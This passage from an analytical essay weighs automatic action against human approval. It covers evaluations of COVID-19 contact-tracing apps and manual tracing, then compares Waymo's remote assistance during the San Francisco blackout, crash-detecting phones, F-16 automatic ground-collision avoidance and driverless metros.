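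Ferretti and colleagues estimated that each infected person in the early Chinese epidemic infected 2.0 others. Of these infections, 0.9 came from people who did not yet have symptoms, 0.8 from people who did, 0.2 from contaminated surroundings and 0.1 from people who never developed symptoms. An epidemic shrinks when the total is below 1. Isolating everyone the moment they fell ill would remove the 0.8 and perhaps part of the 0.2, leaving 1.0 to 1.2. To get the total reliably below 1, somebody must also reach their contacts before those contacts become infectious.

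The model varied the share of ill people who isolate, the share of contacts who go into quarantine, and the delay before both happen. *Quantifying dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests that epidemic control is feasible* (Ferretti, 2020), a set of slides on the same work, shows results for delays of 0, 4, 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours from the first symptoms. The 72-hour delay represents manual tracing, and no delay represents an app.

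For a contact who catches the virus two days before the first patient's symptoms begin, the table gives the share of the contact's own onward infections that would normally have happened by the time a warning arrives. The shares are calculated from the published timing curve.

| Delay after first patient's symptoms | Onward infections already past |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 day | 15% |
| 2 days | 31% |
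| 3 days | 50% |

By this calculation, a tracer who calls on the third day can prevent at most half of the contact's onward infections, however well the tracer judges ventilation. A crude warning on the first day could prevent nearly all of them, if the person obeys it. Ferretti and colleagues concluded that manual tracing was too slow and that health services could not expand it enough once the epidemic had grown. They still allowed for public health staff to override the algorithm when staff had more specific evidence.

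However, the comparison overstates the app's benefit, because the delay is counted from the first symptoms and so includes the time a patient takes to seek a test and get the result. An app removes only the time between the result and the warning. To get close to zero delay, it would have to warn contacts as soon as somebody reported symptoms, and many people with symptoms would turn out to have a cold.

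In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper looking at COVID-19 contact tracing strategies*, David Bonsall of the Oxford team said that, in the team's simulations, warning contacts as soon as someone requested a test prevented twice as many infections as tracing them 48 hours after testing. He said tracing had to happen within 48 hours of symptoms to be useful. At the time, British home tests went by post and could take three to five days, a delay no app could make up for.

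A second model, by Kretzschmar and colleagues, separated the testing delay from the tracing delay. It assumed manual tracing took at least three days and an app took no time. Live Science's *Contact tracing won't curb COVID-19 spread if testing is too slow* reports that manual tracing controlled the epidemic in the model only if people got a test result on the day their symptoms began. With an app, the result could come two days after symptoms began, provided the system reached 80% of contacts.

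The app's main advantage was an assumption in both models. Maccari and Cagno objected that Ferretti and colleagues treated the app as a factor that speeds up tracing without examining whether phones could detect the right contacts. The assumed delay for manual tracing matters just as much. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore to mitigate COVID-19* reported that full automation was 9.8 hours faster when Singapore later compared the two arrangements. The models had assumed a saving of days. Daniel Lawson, a statistician at Bristol, told the Science Media Centre that the need for speed was a mathematical truth, but that the figures in Kretzschmar's study depended heavily on its assumptions.

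### Strangers, officials and the number of users

People can name only the contacts they know and remember. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) estimates, using data from Norway's first app, that manual tracing could not have identified at least 11% of the close contacts the app discovered. The share of infections that tracers would miss might be larger. Maccari and Cagno calculate that 29% of Italian infections in spring 2020, excluding those in retirement homes, happened outside the family, hospitals and workplaces. Italy was under restrictions for most of that time, and people probably meet more strangers in normal life.

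This is a strong argument for having a sensor, and Bay and colleagues made it themselves. It doesn't favour either human tracers or automatic warnings, because a tracer with TraceTogether data can phone a stranger from the tram as easily as an automatic system can send them a warning.

Privacy is an argument for automation, because a human tracer can't call people without learning who they are. Researchers at the University of Washington, who designed a system without a central authority, warned that central registration would let a government agency identify individual users and carry out mass surveillance. In *Privacy-Preserving Automated Exposure Notification*, Canetti, Kalai and colleagues (2020) saw a risk that someone would covertly collect data about the whole population. Singapore's design reduced these risks by keeping encounter records on the phone until a user tested positive,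 but the health authority still held users' phone numbers and the encryption key.

Automatic systems leak some information too. Maccari and Cagno point out that a user who learns when an encounter took place may be able to work out who the infected person was. Some people who worried about surveillance also still wanted to keep human tracers. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote that even the best-designed app would be no substitute for interviews.

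Privacy also affects safety through the number of people who install the app, since an encounter counts only if both people have it. Ferretti and colleagues give the effect of tracing as:

(share of people using the app)² × chance of detecting an infectious contact × reduction in infectiousness after a warning

In early April 2020, about one in six people in Singapore had installed TraceTogether. If users and non-users mixed at random, the app could cover only about one encounter in 36, because both people needed it, however good the tracers were. If a design that kept officials out raised the share of users from 40% to 60%, coverage would rise from 16% of encounters to 36%. The extra coverage could outweigh a fair number of errors about walls and meeting rooms, but only if people obeyed automatic warnings roughly as readily as they obeyed a tracer on the phone.

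## Contact-tracing apps: what was measured after launch

England and Wales launched their app on 24 September 2020. It used Apple and Google's system, so phones warned their owners without a human tracer first reviewing the encounter. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that these warnings averted about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths in the app's first year. The figures come from a model because averted infections cannot be counted directly, and the range for cases is 450,000 to 1.4 million.

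The evaluators included Ferretti and Wymant, who had argued for automatic tracing in 2020, and at least one employee of the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app. But they set out their assumptions in enough detail for readers to see which ones matter.

### Seven million warnings

Over the year, users reported about 2.1 million positive tests in the app, and phones displayed about 7 million warnings, or 3.3 per reported case. A warning usually arrived within four hours if the phone was on.

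The number of phones with tracing switched on peaked at 13.9 million in late June 2021, equal to 29% of people over 16. Both people in an encounter need the app, so if users and non-users mixed at random, it would cover only about 8% of encounters between over-16s. Mixing probably wasn't random, since uptake varied considerably from place to place.

Most warnings were false alarms. Between October and December 2020, 5–7% of the people who received one later reported a positive test, close to the 6.6% infection rate among contacts in the early Chinese study. The share who were infected was higher, because some infected people never took a test or never reported the result. Nationally, there were 1.5 to 3 times as many infections as recorded cases during the year, but even if the 5–7% figure were tripled, about four in five warnings would still have been false.

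Still, the warnings identified people at higher risk. The odds of reporting a positive test were usually more than three times as high for recently warned users as for others. The ratio ranged from 2.4 to 77, peaking in May 2021. In the Dublin tram tests, by contrast, warnings had been unrelated to which passengers were near each other.

That doesn't prove that the phones measured distance well, because someone who goes out a lot, or lives in a town with an outbreak, will receive more warnings and also catch the virus more often. From late April 2021 the app also advised users who received a warning to book a test, which probably raised the May figure. The accuracy of the distance measurements matters less for public health than for engineering, because a warning that reaches people in risky places is useful even if the measured distance was wrong.

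### From warnings to cases averted

For each day, Kendall and colleagues multiplied five factors:

warnings × share of recipients infected × share of infectious period left × reduction in risky contacts × size of the onward chain

The onward chain is the number of later cases that would have followed from the contact without the warning. If 6 of 100 people warned are infected, each has half the infectious period left, and each cuts risky contacts by 60%, the first four factors give 1.8, which is like taking about two infectious people out of circulation. The published total works out to about 14 cases averted per 100 warnings, so the average chain would have to be about eight cases long.

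The least certain behavioural factor is the reduction in risky contacts, because data on what people did after a warning were scarce. Kendall and colleagues assumed a reduction of 60% until mid-May 2021 (plausible range 38% to 82%) and 40% after that (20% to 60%). The estimated number of cases averted is proportional to this factor, and they varied it to produce the range around their estimates.

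The length of the chain of infection matters at least as much. If an app cuts transmission by 1% in each round of infection, there will be about 11% fewer new cases after twelve rounds, or roughly two months. A small effect can therefore add up to a large total, but only if governments and the public would have acted the same way without the app, as the model assumes. Without it, many more cases might have led to a longer lockdown or frightened people into staying at home, and either would have shortened the chains.

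Other choices make the estimate too low. Kendall and colleagues did not count any effect the app had after a person had another reason to suspect infection, such as symptoms or a call from a tracer. They also did not account for the possibility that users avoided crowds to escape a warning.

In an earlier study of the app's first three months, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues used a model of this kind to estimate that the app had reduced cases by 13%. When they compared areas with higher and lower uptake instead, the estimate was 24%. This second method captures indirect effects, but its estimate may also include the effects of other differences between areas, such as more cautious residents. The comparison was no longer workable for the full year because immunity differed between areas and people travelled more once restrictions eased.

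### A looser rule

The best evidence that the warnings themselves had an effect comes from a change in the app's settings. On 29 October 2020, the developers lowered the risk score at which the app warned its user. Warnings per reported case rose 2.9-fold, and the estimated effect on cases rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold.

By these figures, each extra warning did between 74% and 95% as much good as an original one, so the first rule had evidently held back many useful warnings. This is the trade-off from the million cases, and the designers had at first put too much weight on avoiding false alarms.

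The evidence is weaker than it looks because the number of warnings is one of the factors in the model, so any increase in warnings raises the model's estimate almost automatically. Only the comparison between areas could have shown that the extra warnings were useless. England also entered its second lockdown a week after the change, which altered how people met.

People chose the looser rule, but their choice applied to millions of phones at once. Under Singapore's BlueTrace arrangement, contact tracers could adjust the filter for a single patient. Nobody measured how much that finer adjustment helped.

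### Washington State and Canada

Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, applied a version of the same model to the state's system, WA Notify. They estimated that it averted 64,000 cases (range 35,000 to 92,000) between March 2021 and February 2022. The state recorded about 1.1 million cases in that time, so the estimated reduction was between 5% and 6%.

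Elder and colleagues published average values for each factor, which makes it possible to see where the cases come from. The last column in this table is the product of the others:

| Period | Warnings | Recipients infected | Recipients who quarantined | Onward infections still preventable | Chain size | Cases averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–June 2021 | 28,000 | 3.7% | 56% | 40% | 11 | 2,600 |
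| July–November 2021 | 162,000 | 1.6% | 56% | 32% | 27 | 12,500 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | 899,000 | 2.2% | 56% | 53% | 7 | 41,000 |

(The total is 56,000 instead of 64,000 because the table uses averages, while Elder and colleagues calculated each day separately.)

Without the chains of later infections, the total would be about 6,600, so nearly nine-tenths of the averted cases are inferred using the model. Most of these fall in the Omicron winter, when the virus was so common that a person who avoided infection from one source might soon have been exposed to another. The estimate is too high because the model excludes this possibility by assuming that nobody belongs to more than one chain at a time.

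The 56% comes from an online survey of people who had opened a warning. People who stayed at home may have been more willing to answer, and some would have stayed at home anyway because they felt ill. Others took precautions that the survey did not count, such as wearing a mask. Elder and colleagues tried values from 30% to 80% instead. Scaling the central estimate in proportion to those two values almost exactly reproduces the published range, so the range reflects little of the uncertainty in the chains.

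In Canada, a 2022 evaluation by Sun and colleagues at McGill University estimated that the COVID Alert app averted roughly 6,000 to 11,000 infections between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most. The evaluation relied on a similar model, which always estimates a positive effect if the app warns any infected people who then stay at home. Its agreement that the effect was positive is therefore not independent confirmation.

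### How much faster the warnings were

If tracing were instant, as the 2020 model assumed for apps, 95% of a contact's onward infections would still be preventable. In Washington, the share was between 32% and 53%. The same timing calculation gives about that share for a delay of three days or more, which is the delay the model assumed for manual tracing.

Most of the delay in warning contacts came before the app could send an alert. Elder and colleagues illustrate the system with a user who catches the virus on day 0, takes a test on day 4 and receives a code to enter on day 7. Even if the phone warns contacts within hours of that code, the warning arrives a week after the user was infected.

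Apps saved some time compared with tracers. In a 2021 study of infected people and their contacts in Zurich, Ballouz and colleagues found that contacts outside the household whom the Swiss app had warned went into quarantine about a day earlier than those it had not warned. People chose whether to install the app, and those who install a tracing app may also be quicker to stay at home. A benefit of one day is still plausible, and it is worthwhile because a contact can pass on 15% or more of their onward infections in a day.

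In Singapore, where tracers stayed in charge, the government reported that TraceTogether and a venue check-in system cut the average tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. This was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from the experience tracers gained in the meantime. But if even half of it came from the technology, giving tracers better data saved as much time as removing them did in Zurich. The later Singapore comparison, in which full automation was 9.8 hours faster, also suggests that a well-equipped tracing service need not be days slower than an app.

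### Tracers in a surge

Few countries kept their tracers as well supplied. In England, manual tracers reached fewer contacts per case when case numbers were high, as the queueing calculation predicts for a service with limited staff. The app could process any number of positive tests, so its warnings rose roughly in line with reported cases.

Lockdowns may explain some of the fall in manual tracing, since people who stay at home have fewer contacts to name. But lockdowns also shift contacts into the household, where tracers do comparatively well, so staffing is the more likely explanation for much of the fall.

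Manual tracing had also become partly automated. The service gradually introduced online forms for infected people to complete and automatic text messages to the contacts whose numbers they gave, so no tracer had to approve a warning before it was sent. Contacts per case still fell in busy periods. In the last week of routine tracing in England, in February 2022, the service reached 68% of recent close contacts.

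The two methods also found different people. Tracers could reach children, who were too young to use the app, but could not reach strangers as the app could. Nobody knows how many contacts heard from both.

### Where the automatic system waited for people

In Washington, the app could warn others only after an infected user took a test, requested a verification code, used the code to confirm the result and chose to publish the phone's keys. Users confirmed about 155,000 positive tests with these codes, around 14% of the cases the state recorded.

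In England and Wales, the app automatically received the results of tests ordered through it, but users who took other tests had to type in a code. Either way, users who tested positive had to agree to share their contacts before the app warned anyone, and Kendall and colleagues estimate that only 40–55% did. If everyone had agreed, the number of warnings might have roughly doubled.

The patient is an informant when reporting the result and an approver when agreeing to share it. As an approver, the patient doesn't judge whether contacts are in danger, and may not share the result because of privacy worries or illness. The app then doesn't warn those contacts, just as if a tracer had wrongly dismissed a real exposure. Designers had good reasons to ask for consent, but any count of the system's misses should include exposures that went unreported because the patient didn't give it.

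The person who receives a warning still has to act on it. The app can't make anyone stay at home, and a warning doesn't help a recipient who can't afford to miss work.

### The pingdemic

In June and July 2021, as restrictions eased and the Delta variant spread, the app sent so many warnings that newspapers called it a "pingdemic". The app's loose rule for sending warnings, rising case numbers and crowded pubs all increased the total, and no human tracer reviewed the warnings before they went out. The app's ability to keep pace with cases had been an advantage the previous winter, but it now led to more requests to isolate than many people would accept.

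Recently warned users were still at least twice as likely to report a positive test as other users, although this ratio had fallen a long way since May. Kendall and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the number of cases in the population. When the virus is widespread, people without a warning test positive more often too, so the ratio falls even if the sensor works as well as before. Some users may also have deleted the app after a warning and never reported their positive test.

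The number of phones with tracing switched on fell by about a quarter, from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million by 24 September, which would have cut the share of encounters covered by about two-fifths. Annoyance was part of the reason, but vaccination and the end of restrictions may also have led people to switch the app off.

The authorities responded by changing the rules. The developers altered how the app treated contacts of people without symptoms, and from 16 August it advised many vaccinated users to take a test instead of isolating. A test can check a warning within days or even minutes, so a false alarm is much less disruptive. Although the radio stayed the same, this probably helped wrongly warned users more than a better distance estimate would have.

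Cases fell steeply right after the pingdemic. The warnings may have contributed, as some researchers have suggested, but schools also closed for the summer at about the same time.

### What a spreadsheet error showed about tracers

Public health services traced contacts for decades before smartphones existed. *Chapter 7*, the contact-tracing chapter of an official British review updated in January 2023, notes that the method works to varying degrees against many, but not all, infectious diseases. In England, an accident made it possible to measure how well contact tracing worked against COVID-19.

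Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, 15,841 positive results, about a fifth of all cases in that period, reached the national tracing system late. The health authorities were transferring laboratory data in a spreadsheet format with a limited number of rows, and the results that did not fit were left out. The patients had received their results, but for several days no tracer called to ask about their contacts.

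Some areas lost far more cases than others, largely by chance. In a 2021 *PNAS* study, the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used this variation to compare areas that had been on similar paths beforehand. The areas with more delayed cases went on to have more infections and deaths. Fetzer and Graeber estimated that tracing a case promptly was associated with 63% fewer infections over the next six weeks, and 66% fewer deaths, than when tracers received the case late.

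This is the strongest causal evidence on either side of the dispute, because neither patients nor officials chose which cases to delay. It also concerns almost only human tracing, because the app had launched one day before the error began. The estimate still depends on the areas being comparable, and infections spread between areas. Six weeks of onward spread also magnify the effect of each missed call, as chains of infection do in the app models.

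The result supports both sides. Manual tracing evidently prevented many infections, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it was too slow to matter. But the harm came from a delay of about a week or less, so speed mattered as much as the Oxford team had said. The tracers' judgement could not help, because they had no way to know that patients were missing from their lists. An automatic check comparing the number of results sent with the number received would have caught the fault.

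### What the public inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, examines the systems of all four UK nations up to June 2022. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that the apps had accessibility problems, particularly for digitally excluded groups, and that people who had to isolate received too little financial and practical support.

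Both findings concern factors used to calculate cases averted. People without a suitable phone receive no warnings, however well the app works. The number of cases averted is proportional to the reduction in risky contacts, so raising that reduction from 40% to 60% would avert 50% more cases. Sick pay might have achieved that more easily than any change to the algorithm, and it would also have made the tracers' calls more effective.

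The Inquiry favoured a single UK-wide tracing system. The association of the UK's local public health directors welcomed the plan but wanted local government involved from the start, with access to data down to postcode level (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*). It agreed with the Inquiry that data collection and evaluation had fallen short. A group of bereaved families in Wales was much more critical. Its leaders thought the Inquiry had given a chronology with little analysis, and they worried about what central control would mean for the devolved nations (McNicholls Vale, 2026, *Covid group receive "most disappointing report to date"*).

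Earlier evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) gives a reason for their concern. According to this submission, the national service led tracing at first, but it gradually became clear that local teams were better placed to lead it, even for cases that were not complex. Another submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) criticised tracers for reaching new cases too slowly. Neither is a controlled comparison, but the first suggests that it matters to know how to reach a particular community and get an answer, which the 2020 debate largely overlooked. This knowledge helps once a warning is due, whether a phone or a tracer made that decision.

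### Who was right in 2020

No study randomly assigned people to receive either automatic warnings or warnings that a tracer had to approve. In England, the app and human tracers operated at the same time, and either could warn a contact. Kendall and colleagues therefore measured what an app adds where tracers already work, while Fetzer and Graeber measured what prompt human tracing adds when an app has only just launched. Comparing the two results can't show which method is better.

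The evidence supports Bay's "no" to replacing manual tracing. The apps missed people who did not have one, about half of infected users declined to share their contacts, and the best causal evidence is for human tracing. The Oxford team was right that phone calls would not keep up with a surge and that delay was harmful, but the apps never delivered the near-instant warnings the team had proposed. Their opponents' most distinctive claim, that warnings are more accurate when a tracer knows about walls and ventilation, remains untested.

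A rough calculation suggests when a tracer's approval might be worth the wait. If an automatic warning arrives one day after the first patient's symptoms begin, when 85% of the contact's onward infections are still preventable, and the contact cuts risky meetings by 60%, the warning prevents 51% of those infections. A tracer who takes 9.8 hours longer, as in Singapore, leaves about 78% preventable, and so prevents more if the phone call persuades the contact to cut risky meetings by more than about 65%, which a good tracer might well manage. If a backlog adds two more days, only half the infections are still preventable, and even a contact who followed the tracer's advice perfectly would prevent no more than the automatic warning did.

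## Robotaxis, crash-detecting phones, fighter jets and driverless metros

When contact tracers fell behind, their warnings went out late. When a driverless taxi waits for a person, it may also block a lane that an ambulance needs. Robotaxis, crash-detecting phones, fighter jets and driverless metros all leave most of the work to the machine, but they give people different powers and respond differently when nobody answers:

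| System | What the person can do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | Remote worker answers the car's question | Car waits, or its software settles the question |
| Crash-detecting phone or watch | Owner can cancel the emergency call | Phone makes the call |
| F-16 with automatic ground-collision avoidance | Pilot flies, and can override the recovery | Aircraft pulls up |
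| Driverless metro | Control-room staff can stop trains | Trains keep running unless the system detects a fault |

### How a robotaxi asks for advice

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has remote workers who advise its cars but do not steer them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement after Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies in February 2026. In both cases, the vehicle's software controls the steering and brakes and can reject the advice.

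According to Waymo's reply to the senator, a car sends a request when its software finds a situation ambiguous. The request goes to an available worker certified for that type of question. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle. The software checks any suggested path against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

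Waymo says the average time from a car's request to a worker's reply is "a matter of seconds". The software resolves most requests before anyone replies. About 70 workers are on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. In February 2026 the fleet had about 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each worker on duty.

Signals take a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the overseas ones. A car going 25 miles an hour covers about 1.1 metres in the extra tenth of a second. The extra delay could matter to someone steering the car, but much less to someone reporting that a traffic light is dark.

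*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, takes network delay more seriously. Among the companies that gave figures, the average one-way delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe limit for remote assistance. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help vehicles. That frequency probably matters more to the safety of a waiting car than network delay does, because it determines how long the queue for a worker can get.

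Companies also give remote staff different powers. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. May Mobility's staff can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes but is not usually permitted to make. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

Waymo describes all input from its workers as advice, but a worker's role depends on the question they are answering. A worker who reports what is in the road is an informant, while one who confirms that a stationary car may proceed is an approver if the car waits for the answer, even though the software still drives.

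### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights started to go dark at about noon. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

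It also worked for the first few hours of this one. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told cars to park or return to their depots.

The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also recorded 1,593 stops in which, under the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. The county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* counts these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were about two stops per car. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four successful crossings.

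More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so most of the cars needed a reply rather than a tow. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once and each reply had taken 30 seconds, 70 workers serving no other cities would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. By then, the first cars could have reached another dark junction and sent another request. As the queueing calculation showed, such a backlog grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can clear them.

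Most of the known harm was to people outside the cars. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

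Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut overloaded both the cars' source of help and the number firefighters call to get a car moved. It also shows that stopping is only partly a safe state for a robotaxi, since a stationary car may protect its passenger while endangering someone several streets away.

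Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if each worker handles one car's request at a time.

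Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. One fact supplied to the whole fleet can therefore replace many separate approvals. Like logging an equipment test in advance at the petrol tank, this depends on the information being correct and up to date. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

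A car that sends fewer requests may also cross when a worker would have made it wait. Outsiders can't judge how often that would happen, because Waymo keeps confidential the share of requests in which workers change a car's plan. Waymo also withheld the number of stops at first, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but disclosed it three weeks later. At the March hearing, its representatives promised better staffing for surges but gave no numbers.

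### A wrong answer about a school bus

Three weeks after the power cut, a quick reply caused a different problem. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out.

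The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" It had safely stopped, but the worker wrongly answered no, and the car then passed the bus illegally. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymo's, did the same. Nobody was hurt.

All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their software would reject dangerous advice. Software can do that when its sensors detect the danger, as with the cyclist. It is much harder when the software has requested help because it can't interpret the sensor data. The worker's answer may then be the best information available, and checking it against the software's own uncertain reading adds little.

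Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence had contributed. The worker was in Novi, Michigan, so the Philippine centres were not involved. Waymo had also recalled 3,067 cars in December for a software update while a federal safety agency was looking into earlier school-bus incidents. The NTSB was still investigating the cause in March. One wrong answer is not enough to calculate an error rate, and nobody outside the company can calculate one without the number of requests.

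Remote workers can also help after a crash, when a few seconds' delay in moving the car matters less. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

### Crash rates and new rules

Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were involved in about 180 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the company's human-driver benchmark of just over 1,000. They were involved in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the benchmark of 58.

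Nearly half of the injury crashes avoided were collisions between vehicles at junctions, which fell by 96%. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where a human driver hit a Waymo car.

An independent comparison also favours the cars, though by less. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), the figure was based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

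The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other. Both compare unlike records, because Waymo must report even minor contact, whereas people often don't report their crashes. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because mileage data were not available for other companies.

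These figures measure the cars and their remote staff together. Nobody has published a crash rate for the same cars without remote help, so the data support driverless taxis as Waymo runs them but can't show whether the remote staff make them safer. The figures also leave out incidents that aren't crashes, such as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They must also report when vehicles become immobilised.

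The rules set training standards for remote staff. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a special permit, while remote assistants need only a driving licence. An earlier draft would have required permits for both. The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders but not to requests from the cars, which overloaded the system in December. At the federal level, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill covering remote workers' location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting.

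### Phones that call for help

Unlike a robotaxi, a phone that detects a car crash can't wait for an answer, because its owner may be unconscious. Apple introduced crash detection on its phones and watches in September 2022. The device looks for a combination of violent deceleration, a sudden change in speed, a loud noise, and the change in air pressure when an airbag inflates. When it detects a crash, it sounds an alarm and displays an option to cancel. If the owner doesn't respond within about 20 seconds, it calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with its location.

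The owner has the same kind of job as a patient wearing a defibrillator vest, who only needs to know their own condition.

A skier's hard fall can register as a car crash on a phone's sensors, and the skier may not notice an alarm from a phone under a thick jacket. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that the dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, had received 185 automatic crash calls between 13 and 22 January. If each took five minutes to check, they would have taken more than 15 hours of dispatchers' time. The centre's interim director, Trina Dummer, feared that dispatchers would become desensitised to the calls.

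The skiers knew they were unhurt but didn't notice the phone's prompt. A longer countdown would give them more time to notice it, but would also delay help for everyone who was injured. A louder alarm, a stronger vibration or a better way of telling a ski slope from a road would not add that delay.

Apple released several software updates that winter. In the release notes, it described the changes to crash detection only as "optimizations" and gave no false-alarm rate from before or after them, so the notes don't show how much the updates helped or whether the phones now miss more real crashes.

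Some rescues involving crash-detecting phones are well documented. In December 2022, a car left a mountain road in the Angeles National Forest in California and fell about 300 feet into a canyon with no mobile signal. An iPhone detected the crash and used a satellite link to connect the two occupants with help, and a helicopter crew lifted them out. The occupants could still respond and give rescuers more information. Two months earlier, in Lincoln, Nebraska, a phone had alerted police to a crash after its owner did not respond, but all six people in the car died.

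Such cases show that the automatic call can work, but not how many lives it saves. On a busy road, a passer-by might have called within a minute anyway. The benefit is probably greatest on empty roads at night. Estimating it would require comparing when help arrived with and without the automatic call. Dispatch centres can count false calls, but not the crashes that phones fail to detect, because those produce no automatic call.

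### Jets that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot has much less time to react than a crash victim. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The system repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

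The system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so an earlier recovery could disrupt an attack or steer the aircraft into another's path. Pilots might then turn the system off, as Hobbs and Li found they were inclined to do after nuisance activations.

Waiting also reduces false alarms. A steep dive at high altitude may be deliberate, but a pilot still diving with almost no room left to pull up is much more likely to be unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The pilot has nearly all the available time to act, and the automatic system intervenes only in what remains. The system backs up the pilot, the reverse of the tank example, in which an operator backs up an automatic shut-off.

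The pilot can override the recovery with the control stick, which helps if the map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong. But the system does not request approval before it acts. At 650 knots, an aircraft covers about 670 metres in two seconds, so even a quick reply could come too late.

A recording from Arizona in 2016 shows a student pilot fainting in a hard turn. The F-16 went into a supersonic dive while the instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly called on the student to recover. The instructor was supervising attentively but could act only through the student, who was unconscious. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew home.

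By 2019, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven F-16s, and the total has risen since. The count is persuasive because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. But it relies on a judgement about what would have happened without the system, since some pilots might have recovered in time. A full assessment would need the number of needless recoveries, the crashes the system failed to prevent, and the hours flown with and without it. The hours matter because pilots may also have changed how they train or fly since 2014.

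### Trains without drivers

Driverless metros have a much easier task than jets or robotaxis. The train can only move along the track, and the signalling system tracks where the other trains are. Fences, tunnels and, on many lines, platform doors keep people away. Stopping is usually safe because no other traffic needs to get past and the signals hold back the trains behind.

Control-room staff supervise the trains and can stop them, talk to passengers and send someone to a train that can't restart. A fault that a driver might have fixed in a minute can therefore cause a longer delay while a technician walks along the track. But a driverless line doesn't have to cancel a train because a driver is ill, and Paris can keep its automatic lines running during drivers' strikes.

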